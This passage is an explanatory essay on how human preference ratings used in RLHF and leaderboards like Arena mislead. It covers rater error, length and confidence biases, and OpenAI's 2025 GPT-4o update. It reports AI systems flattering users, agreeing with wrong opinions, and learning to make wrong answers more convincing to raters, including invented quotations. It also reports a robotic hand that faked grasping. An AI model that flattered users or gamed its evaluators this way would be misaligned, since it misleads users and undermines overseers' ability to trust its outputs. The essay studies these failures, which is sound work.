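However, rating errors can skew in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half scored prompts 13 points lower on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

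Careful raters disagree on close calls because the responses are about equally good, or because each is better in a different way. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the 2020 summary data. The 22 raters split 11 to 11 on two similar summaries of a question about a road trip. For a post by someone dating a separated man, all 22 preferred the summary that explained the situation more clearly.

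Asking raters the same question again helps to identify close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so in 74% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are small enough that it could be chance. Sometimes a rater has no preference but must still answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

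More ratings of a close call give a better estimate of how raters split, but they don't produce a winner. This does little harm, since the reward model learns to give the two responses similar scores. Close calls can also be useful in training. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement was the least accurate, but the one trained on a mixture of high and low agreement worked better than the one trained on the pairs with the most agreement. For responses with different faults, Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters to describe a problem instead of choosing a winner. Two people may disagree about which fault is worse but agree that both are faults.

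Raters with different values disagree consistently, even when they are careful and the difference between responses is plain. For example, one of the psychiatrists gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for how well they explained the chatbot's limits, and told the interviewers that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, so the average of 3 matched neither expert's opinion.

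Some of that disagreement would disappear if experts compared responses instead of scoring them, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still rank responses in the same order. The low ICCs therefore exaggerate the problem for a reward model trained on comparisons. But the psychiatrists differed in more than strictness. The correlation between scores for empathy and for explaining limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another.

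A single reward score can't represent a disagreement about values. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer frank answers and 40% always prefer gentle ones. A reward model trained on their pooled choices scores frank answers ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. It would learn the same difference if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the frank answer 60% of the time. Optimisation can then produce a policy that almost always gives the answer the majority prefers. If both styles are equally common under the reference policy, the optimal policy is frank 60% of the time when the KL penalty coefficient β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

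Collecting more ratings per response shows how raters are split. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each response to a set of open-ended prompts, so that researchers could study how opinions vary when several answers are equally valid. But developers also need to ask the same people more than once to learn whether raters hold firm, opposing views or are individually undecided.

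### How many comparisons a result needs

Disagreement also makes it harder to tell which of two models is better. Suppose error-free raters would prefer a new model's responses 55% of the time. With $n$ independent comparisons, the measured win rate has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead in a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the lead must be about 2.8 standard errors:

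$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

Random errors make the lead look smaller. If the true win rate is $w$ and raters pick the wrong response with probability $e$, the measured win rate is $w(1-e) + (1-w)e$, and its lead over 50% is

$$(w - 0.5)(1 - 2e)$$

At an error rate of 17%, a five-point lead looks like 3.3 points. The table gives the number of comparisons needed for the same 80% chance of detection:

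| True win rate | No errors | 10% errors | 17% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,700 | 11,100 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,220 | 1,780 |
| 60% | 190 | 300 | 440 |

When the two options are equally popular and errors are independent, kappa equals $(1-2e)^2$, so a developer can divide the number of comparisons needed with error-free ratings by kappa to get the number actually needed. At a kappa of 0.33, this is about three times as many.

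Rating each pair several times is an inefficient way to reduce this noise if prompts are easy to get. If 17% of ratings are wrong, taking the majority of three ratings cuts the prompts needed for the 55% case from 1,780 to about 1,090, but raises the total number of ratings to about 3,260. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one rating per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible.

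Collecting more ratings doesn't remove all uncertainty. In one test by Ziegler and colleagues, a summarisation policy trained with 60,000 ratings beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of 1,024 posts. The standard error was about 1.6 points, so the random choice of posts can't explain the result. The researchers thought randomness between training runs was the largest source of variation, and reducing it requires training more models.

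### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if different raters, or the same rater on different days, give the same answers. They are valid if they measure what the developer wants to know. Poor reliability limits validity, because when two raters disagree about a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong. But raters can agree almost perfectly and all be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer also meant emotionally supportive. That rater may give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

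The 2019 agreement figures suggest that hired raters may have reliably applied the wrong standard to summaries. If they had used the researchers' standard but made more mistakes, they would have agreed with the researchers more often than with each other. This was true for sentiment, where they agreed with the researchers 44% of the time and with each other 38% of the time. For summaries, they agreed with the researchers 38% of the time and with each other 46% of the time, as if they shared a standard that the researchers didn't. This is only suggestive, because the researcher–rater figures have a margin of error of about five points. But Ziegler and colleagues separately suspected that many raters were mainly checking whether a summary copied its sentences from the post, which is quick to do.

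Human preference ratings can also depend on how developers collect them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs. The two methods gave different results for 58% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate result. The evaluation method also affected which training data seemed better. When people compared pairs, best-of-n with a reward model trained on pairwise choices improved the base model's win rate by 11.2 points, compared with 5.3 for one trained on scores. When people gave scores instead, the improvements were 4 points with the reward model trained on pairwise choices and 5 with the one trained on scores.

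AI judges are often more reliable than people. The language models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This agreement makes their ratings easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar data may also share the same mistakes. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing models on concrete tasks, because the history of machine translation shows that asking people for their opinions tends to reward superficial qualities.

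Collecting more ratings can make an invalid result look more certain. Suppose two models are equally good, but raters choose one 55% of the time because they like its style. With 780 comparisons, a developer has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for that model, the same chance as if raters chose it 55% of the time because it was better.

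## What raters reward that is not quality

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models in 2019, and raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the models copied whole sentences from the source text 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

The copying was selective. The model's summary began with the source's first three words for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". (The pretrained model skipped these openings too, so the ratings may not have taught it this.)

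### Why the summarisers copied

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied, those summaries were accurate, and training reinforced the copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only claims that the source supported.

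They also trained a model that started from supervised fine-tuning and copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate, because it paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. Raters preferred the copying model, which was more accurate, for 80% of posts and 74% of articles.

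The other explanation is that raters may have taken a shortcut by checking for copying. They also preferred the source's first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles, which accuracy alone doesn't explain.

Later work by Stiennon and colleagues suggests a different answer for each dataset. On news, their raters also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, so the researchers examined a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, the raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. They had good reason to mark the human-written summary down, because it left out a key point in 13 of these cases, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written these summaries as highlights, often for readers who had already seen the headline.

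On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly with the 2020 raters, although it had won almost every comparison in 2019. Closer supervision of the raters probably explains much of the change, but Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the posts for quality. The quick-check explanation therefore fits the Reddit results better than the news results.

### Longer responses

A longer summary can include more of the post, so some preference for length is reasonable. To estimate the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which policies wrote the two summaries and the summaries' relative lengths. With the lengths set equal, the trained policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%, so length explained some of the policy's lead but not most of it.

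The reward model favoured length more than the raters did. People edited summaries to improve them, and other people compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. They preferred the improved version 89% of the time when the edit made it longer and 76% when the edit made it shorter. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model also preferred the improved version 89% of the time when it was longer, but only 66% when it was shorter. The paper's main text reports a wider gap for shorter edits, with 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.

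A smaller reward model with 1.3 billion parameters had learned another shortcut. For posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, 66% of the time it preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end. The larger model did so about a quarter of the time.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much training exaggerates a preference for length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, human raters compared long answers to questions. In the Stack Exchange data, upvotes determined which technical answer was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one from a prompt asking for a good response and the other from a prompt asking for a bad one.

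| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that the longer response wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They attributed the rest of the gain to responses getting longer. On WebGPT, the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so few responses could be compared. But length still accounted for 85% of the gain in a run with β at 0.12 instead of 0.04, where the lengths overlapped more.

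They then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. This policy's win rate against the supervised model was 56% on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Training on the learned reward gave 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges in this test were language models imitating people, and they may favour length themselves. But they didn't judge on length alone, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer responses than the length reward did and won only 48% of comparisons.

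The KL penalty seems to explain part of the difference. Without it, the length reward produced even longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD, but win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, which is improbable under the reference policy, so the policy has to lengthen its responses by adding description.

### How a small bias becomes a large trait

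Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable whatever the reason for their scores. In the earlier example of frank and gentle answers, a 60% preference became a 98% habit at β = 0.1. The same calculation applies to length. If raters choose the longer of two responses with probability $p$, the reward model learns nothing else, and the reference policy gives long and short responses equally often, the optimal policy gives a long one with probability

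$$\frac{p^{1/\beta}}{p^{1/\beta} + (1-p)^{1/\beta}}$$

| Raters choose the longer response | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 | Policy at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 73% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 88% |
| 55.7% (as in WebGPT) | 55.7% | 91% | 99.7% |

At β = 1, the policy gives long responses exactly as often as raters prefer them. At the much smaller values developers use, it can give long responses almost every time, even if raters only slightly prefer them.

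Real responses also differ in quality, which competes with length for influence over the policy. Suppose each score is the sum of a quality part and a style part, which are independent and follow bell curves under the reference policy. Under the optimal policy, the average of each part rises by its variance divided by β. The style part therefore supplies a share of the reward gain equal to

$$\frac{\text{variance of style part}}{\text{variance of quality part} + \text{variance of style part}}$$

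If the quality part of the rating has a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the style part 0.2, their variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so style supplies 80% of the gain. Style matters most when a model's responses to the same prompt are about equally good, because training then has little difference in quality to select for. Even if raters' opinions of style are weak, style supplies most of the gain when those opinions vary more from one response to the next than their opinions of quality do.

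This share is also the square of the correlation between style and reward. For the three datasets, the correlations in the earlier table predict that length would account for 52%, 30% and 45% of the gain. The measured shares were 98%, 47% and 73%, so length contributed even more in real training than the simple model predicts. A likely reason is that a policy can learn to write longer responses within a few updates, whereas better content may require knowledge it lacks.

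The reward model can also exaggerate raters' preference for longer responses. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently their reward models predicted each training comparison, and on most comparisons the confidence stayed near zero. Where it was high, the prediction usually favoured the longer response, even when the raters had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model can learn to favour it from a modest imbalance in the comparisons while learning little else.

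Balancing the comparisons by length sometimes works. When Singhal and colleagues did this on Stack Exchange, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and the simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than chance. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. Raising β was no more reliable. Tripling it cut the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120 but didn't change the length on RLCD.

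### Confident and complex wording

Length is at least easy to measure. A confident tone is harder to correct for, because it affects whether raters notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored the responses for overall quality and another marked specific errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 responses themselves. The table covers factual errors and leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer:

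| Hidden instruction | Responses with errors, according to raters | According to the researchers | Raters' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Of the three tones, authoritative responses had the most factual errors by the researchers' count, but raters reported the fewest in them. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their ranking of the tones is uncertain, and they don't claim their judgements were unbiased. But the gap between their error rate and the raters' was about four times as wide for authoritative responses as for cautious ones. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors raters reported, but it did hide repetition,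 which raters found in 3.2% of the complex responses and the researchers found in 15.2%.

Even the factual errors that raters did find had little effect on overall scores. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score that a separate group of raters gave. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A policy trained on such scores could gain more reward by always attempting an answer than by avoiding factual errors.

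Raters' general opinion of a response also affected how they judged specific errors. The researchers sometimes paired a response with the wrong prompt, which makes it irrelevant but doesn't change whether its statements are true. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them. Accuracy ratings therefore partly reflect raters' general opinion of a response, even when raters are asked about accuracy separately.

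Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The correlations alone don't show that raters rewarded the tone, because better answers may also sound more confident. The researchers also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same quality score. The two models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

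### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) is the study that later work cites most often. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reports that raters in the study preferred sycophantic responses to correct ones at significant rates. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites it among studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after RLHF. Wen and colleagues point out that its tests of whether people could be misled used responses from a model instructed to deceive. Those tests show that skilful flattery works on people, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

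Agreeing with the user can earn a high reward even if raters make no mistakes. Suppose users are right in 80% of the prompts where they state an opinion, and raters always choose the correct response. The response that agrees with the user then wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish correct opinions from incorrect ones will score agreement ln 4 (about 1.39) points higher than disagreement. If agreement and disagreement are equally common under the reference policy, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 agrees about a million times as often as it disagrees, including when the user is wrong.

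That would be a modelling error, and developers could reduce it with more comparisons in which the user is mistaken. If the raters can't tell either, or just like agreement, it is a judgement error, and more ratings from the same people won't help. "Via Negativa for AI Alignment" argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two responses loses too much of what the rater knows. That is too strong as a general claim, since balancing the Stack Exchange data removed a similar shortcut without changing the form of the ratings. The argument is more convincing for questions where raters can't judge who is right.

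Sycophancy persists in more recent models. "How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy" lists studies from 2025 that found it in answers to political and medical questions, in conversations that reinforced delusions, and in theorem proving. As the paper notes, these studies record where sycophancy occurs but don't identify its cause, so they can't show how much comes from raters. A 2025 ChatGPT update became the best-known public case.

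### Wrong answers that convince raters

If raters miss errors in confident or well-argued responses, training on their approval could make wrong answers harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem.

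For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on 38,716 comparisons by users of a public chatbot site. For the programming task, the reward was for passing the two simplest unit tests. It correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another.

The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. The ten programming raters were students with experience in Python, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing which model had written them, and earned more for correct judgments.

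| | Reading, chatbot-site reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more mistakes after RLHF | 76% | 71% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reading reward and by 18.3 on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the model answered wrongly both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Once the model had been trained on the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

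Raters spent at least as much time checking outputs after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for both reading models, and spent 558 seconds on the programs written after RLHF, compared with 540 on the earlier ones. But the arguments for wrong answers had improved. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at first and the other by the end. Afterwards they were consistent, and the invented quotations and statistics were more plausible. The programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic after RLHF, so raters relied on writing their own tests instead of reading the code. Some incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote.

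As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, and not reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers convincing.

### Flaws in the reading experiment

How far the result applies to ordinary RLHF is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it had cut the reading passages given to the policy so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. Neither reward model received the passage, so neither could recognise a right answer. In their reruns of the original setup, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

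Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the chatbot-site reward, the full passages, a newer model and prompts that asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, while the slight decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

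Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source. That is a fair description of some rating work, but the paper had presented the setup as standard practice and hadn't mentioned the cuts. The paper is better evidence about what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the truth. The quality part of the score in the earlier formula then hardly varies, so nearly all the reward gain has to come from style.

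The critique leaves some of the findings in place. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, which found that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and they didn't rerun the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, the reward did depend on whether the code worked, though only on two easy tests. But the experiment's software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. With only ten raters, the rise in their mistakes was barely significant (p = 0.049).

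Human preferences did track quality in the corrected experiment. The reward came from people's choices between chatbot responses, not from graded reading questions, yet training on it raised accuracy by 23 points once the passage was available.

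## Preference ratings as the only test of a model

Accuracy rose in the corrected reading experiment but not in the original one by Wen and colleagues. The researchers could tell this only because the questions had known answers. A developer with only preference ratings would probably have seen an improvement both times.

A test is circular if the same kind of rater trains the reward model and then judges the result. A trick that pleases raters raises both the reward during training and the win rate afterwards, even if the responses have not improved.

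In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" that the company Scale AI supplied both the raters who trained their models and the raters who tested them. A high win rate showed that the policy had fitted the raters' choices, but not that those choices captured what the researchers cared about. They printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves, which mattered because the summarisers that raters preferred were mostly copying.

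Replacing the raters with a gold reward model still leaves the test circular, because the gold labels don't include errors of human judgement, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of such an error is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. It would have passed a test by the same people from the same viewpoint.

How much a new test can reveal depends on how much the testers have in common with the original raters. Suppose training raises a model's score with its raters by one point. Of that, 0.4 points come from better answers, 0.3 from a confident tone that nearly everyone likes, 0.2 from a habit that the raters' instructions encouraged, and 0.1 from the quirks of individual raters. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these win rates against the old model (the numbers are invented):

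| Who tests the model | What counts towards its lead | Lead | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original raters | Everything | 1.0 | 73% |
| New raters with the same instructions | Everything except individual quirks | 0.9 | 71% |
| Raters from elsewhere with other instructions | Better answers and confident tone | 0.7 | 67% |
| A direct check of quality | Better answers | 0.4 | 60% |

More ratings from the original pool would make the 73% more precise without bringing it any closer to 60%.

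### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

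A modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above an agreeable one, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.25 points. At β = 0.1, with both answers equally common under the reference policy, the optimal policy is frank 92% of the time. If the thumbs signal has 50% of the weight, the agreeable answer leads by 0.25 points and the policy is agreeable 92% of the time. (OpenAI did not publish its real weights.)

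The tests before release mostly gave good results. Scores on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts looked fine, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and these ratings had also helped to train the model. A policy that had learned to earn approval could therefore be expected to do well.

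Experienced staff at OpenAI spend time with each new model, and some said this one felt slightly off. None named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed a few people's unease against good numbers and launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

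By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is better evidence that OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy than that expert testers should have a veto. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would also stop good releases. Users' opinions were still useful, since their feedback over the first weekend was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring. But the rating buttons record only whether a user liked one reply, which is a different judgement from liking an assistant after several days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

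OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. These changes add evidence that doesn't come from user approval. Two other changes, an optional early trial for volunteers and more weight on long-term satisfaction, still depend on what users like, but over a longer period or with more room for users to explain.

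### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by user votes. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the voter made them while the models were anonymous. Arena fits the same Bradley–Terry model that turns ratings into rewards, but it gives one score to each model instead of one to each response. Its scale resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, on which

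$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another in Arena wins 64% of their matchups, and one point of a reward model's score corresponds to 174 Arena points.

*Chatbot Arena*, the paper in which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues present the project, calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". But according to Arena's *How It Works*, the site also shares some of its voters' feedback with developers, who use it to build better models. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to companies, including those developers.

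In October 2026, Arena reported training an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million of its users' votes combined with rewards from written criteria. The generator reached second place on Arena's own text-to-image leaderboard. That rank may well reflect better pictures, but the same community supplied the training votes and the test votes, so the rank doesn't show whether the pictures are better or only suit this community's habits.

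### Private tests and a tuned Llama 4

The best-known criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It analysed 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

Singh and colleagues' main charge is that a developer could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each scored and publish only the one it chose. They argue that picking the best of many scores inflates the ranking. Meta was testing 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

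Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

Arena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. Against equally strong opponents, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the mean, so the winner would look about 13 points better than it was. A 13-point difference corresponds to a win rate of 52% instead of 50%, and new votes would gradually correct the error.

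New votes don't correct the rest of the gain. If the versions also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing the top scorer gains about 38 points that will persist in later votes. Arena regards this as helping developers find their best model, which is true if voters like the winner for its quality. If they like it for its length or cheerfulness, private testing is best-of-n applied to whole models, with the voters as the reward model. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Arena said it would continue to allow private testing, but if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

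The dispute about access to data is similar. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, and that 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. Arena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because the lower one counts only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the estimate by Singh and colleagues to 38.6%.

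In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts like those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that an AI judge, not people, decides the winner. The objection is partly fair, because nobody measured a gain on the real leaderboard. Still, the result shows that a developer with this data can greatly improve a model's score on this style of test, and the score alone would not show how much the model had improved at other tasks.

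Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affects the ranking because the Bradley–Terry method uses shared opponents to compare two models that were never paired directly. If Arena stops showing those opponents while users' prompts change, the comparison becomes less reliable.

Llama 4 is the clearest case of a model customised to do well in preference ratings. The version Meta entered in Arena in April 2025, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one it had released for download. Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version and changed its rules. A rule can ensure that the ranked model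 is the one people can use, but it can't stop developers from optimising for preference, because RLHF works by training models on human preferences.

### Correcting for style and checking facts

Arena's organisers had already tried to separate style from substance. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, added "style control" for the length of a response and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. In outline, the method adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

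$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + g\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ measures a response's style, and $g$ is the effect of style on voters, which the method estimates from the votes. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log odds, and A's answers are always longer. If the effect of that difference in length, estimated from votes across the site, is 0.30, A's remaining lead is 0.11, which means a win rate of 53%.

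The correction covers only features that software can count. It also removes the average effect of length, including the part due to longer answers containing more useful material. It doesn't detect mistakes either. Arena argued in July 2026 that rewarding good style isn't wrong, and that the bigger concern is a stylish response that hides an error.

Its new factuality ranking measures the errors directly. For a random sample of comparisons, software splits each response into separate claims and keeps those that a web search could confirm or refute. AI agents with search tools then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response with the higher average probability wins that comparison on facts, and a combined Bradley–Terry model weights facts at 25% and votes at 75%.

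Arena checked more than 2 million claims. In ordinary text conversations, responses contained an average of five checkable claims, and 87% of claims were true, which works out to about 0.65 false claims per response. Factuality and preference scores were only weakly positively correlated, and Arena calls them "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best ranked lower as factuality counted for more. Over the past year, preference scores rose at nearly every company, but factuality improved steadily only at OpenAI.

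This is the most direct evidence that votes leave out something important, and it comes from the company with the most to gain from defending them. But Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not reflect what is useful to people. The new measure also ignores how much each claim matters, so padding an answer with obvious truths can raise its score. An answer with one false claim in five scores 80%, and adding five true claims raises it to 90% without correcting the false one. At launch, the default leaderboard still used votes, and users had to switch the factuality ranking on.

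### From votes to working sessions

In June 2026, Arena introduced a ranking for agents that uses the outcomes of sessions instead of votes between two answers. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and compares the outcomes with those of an average model. Random assignment matters because if people chose their own models, different models might get different tasks.

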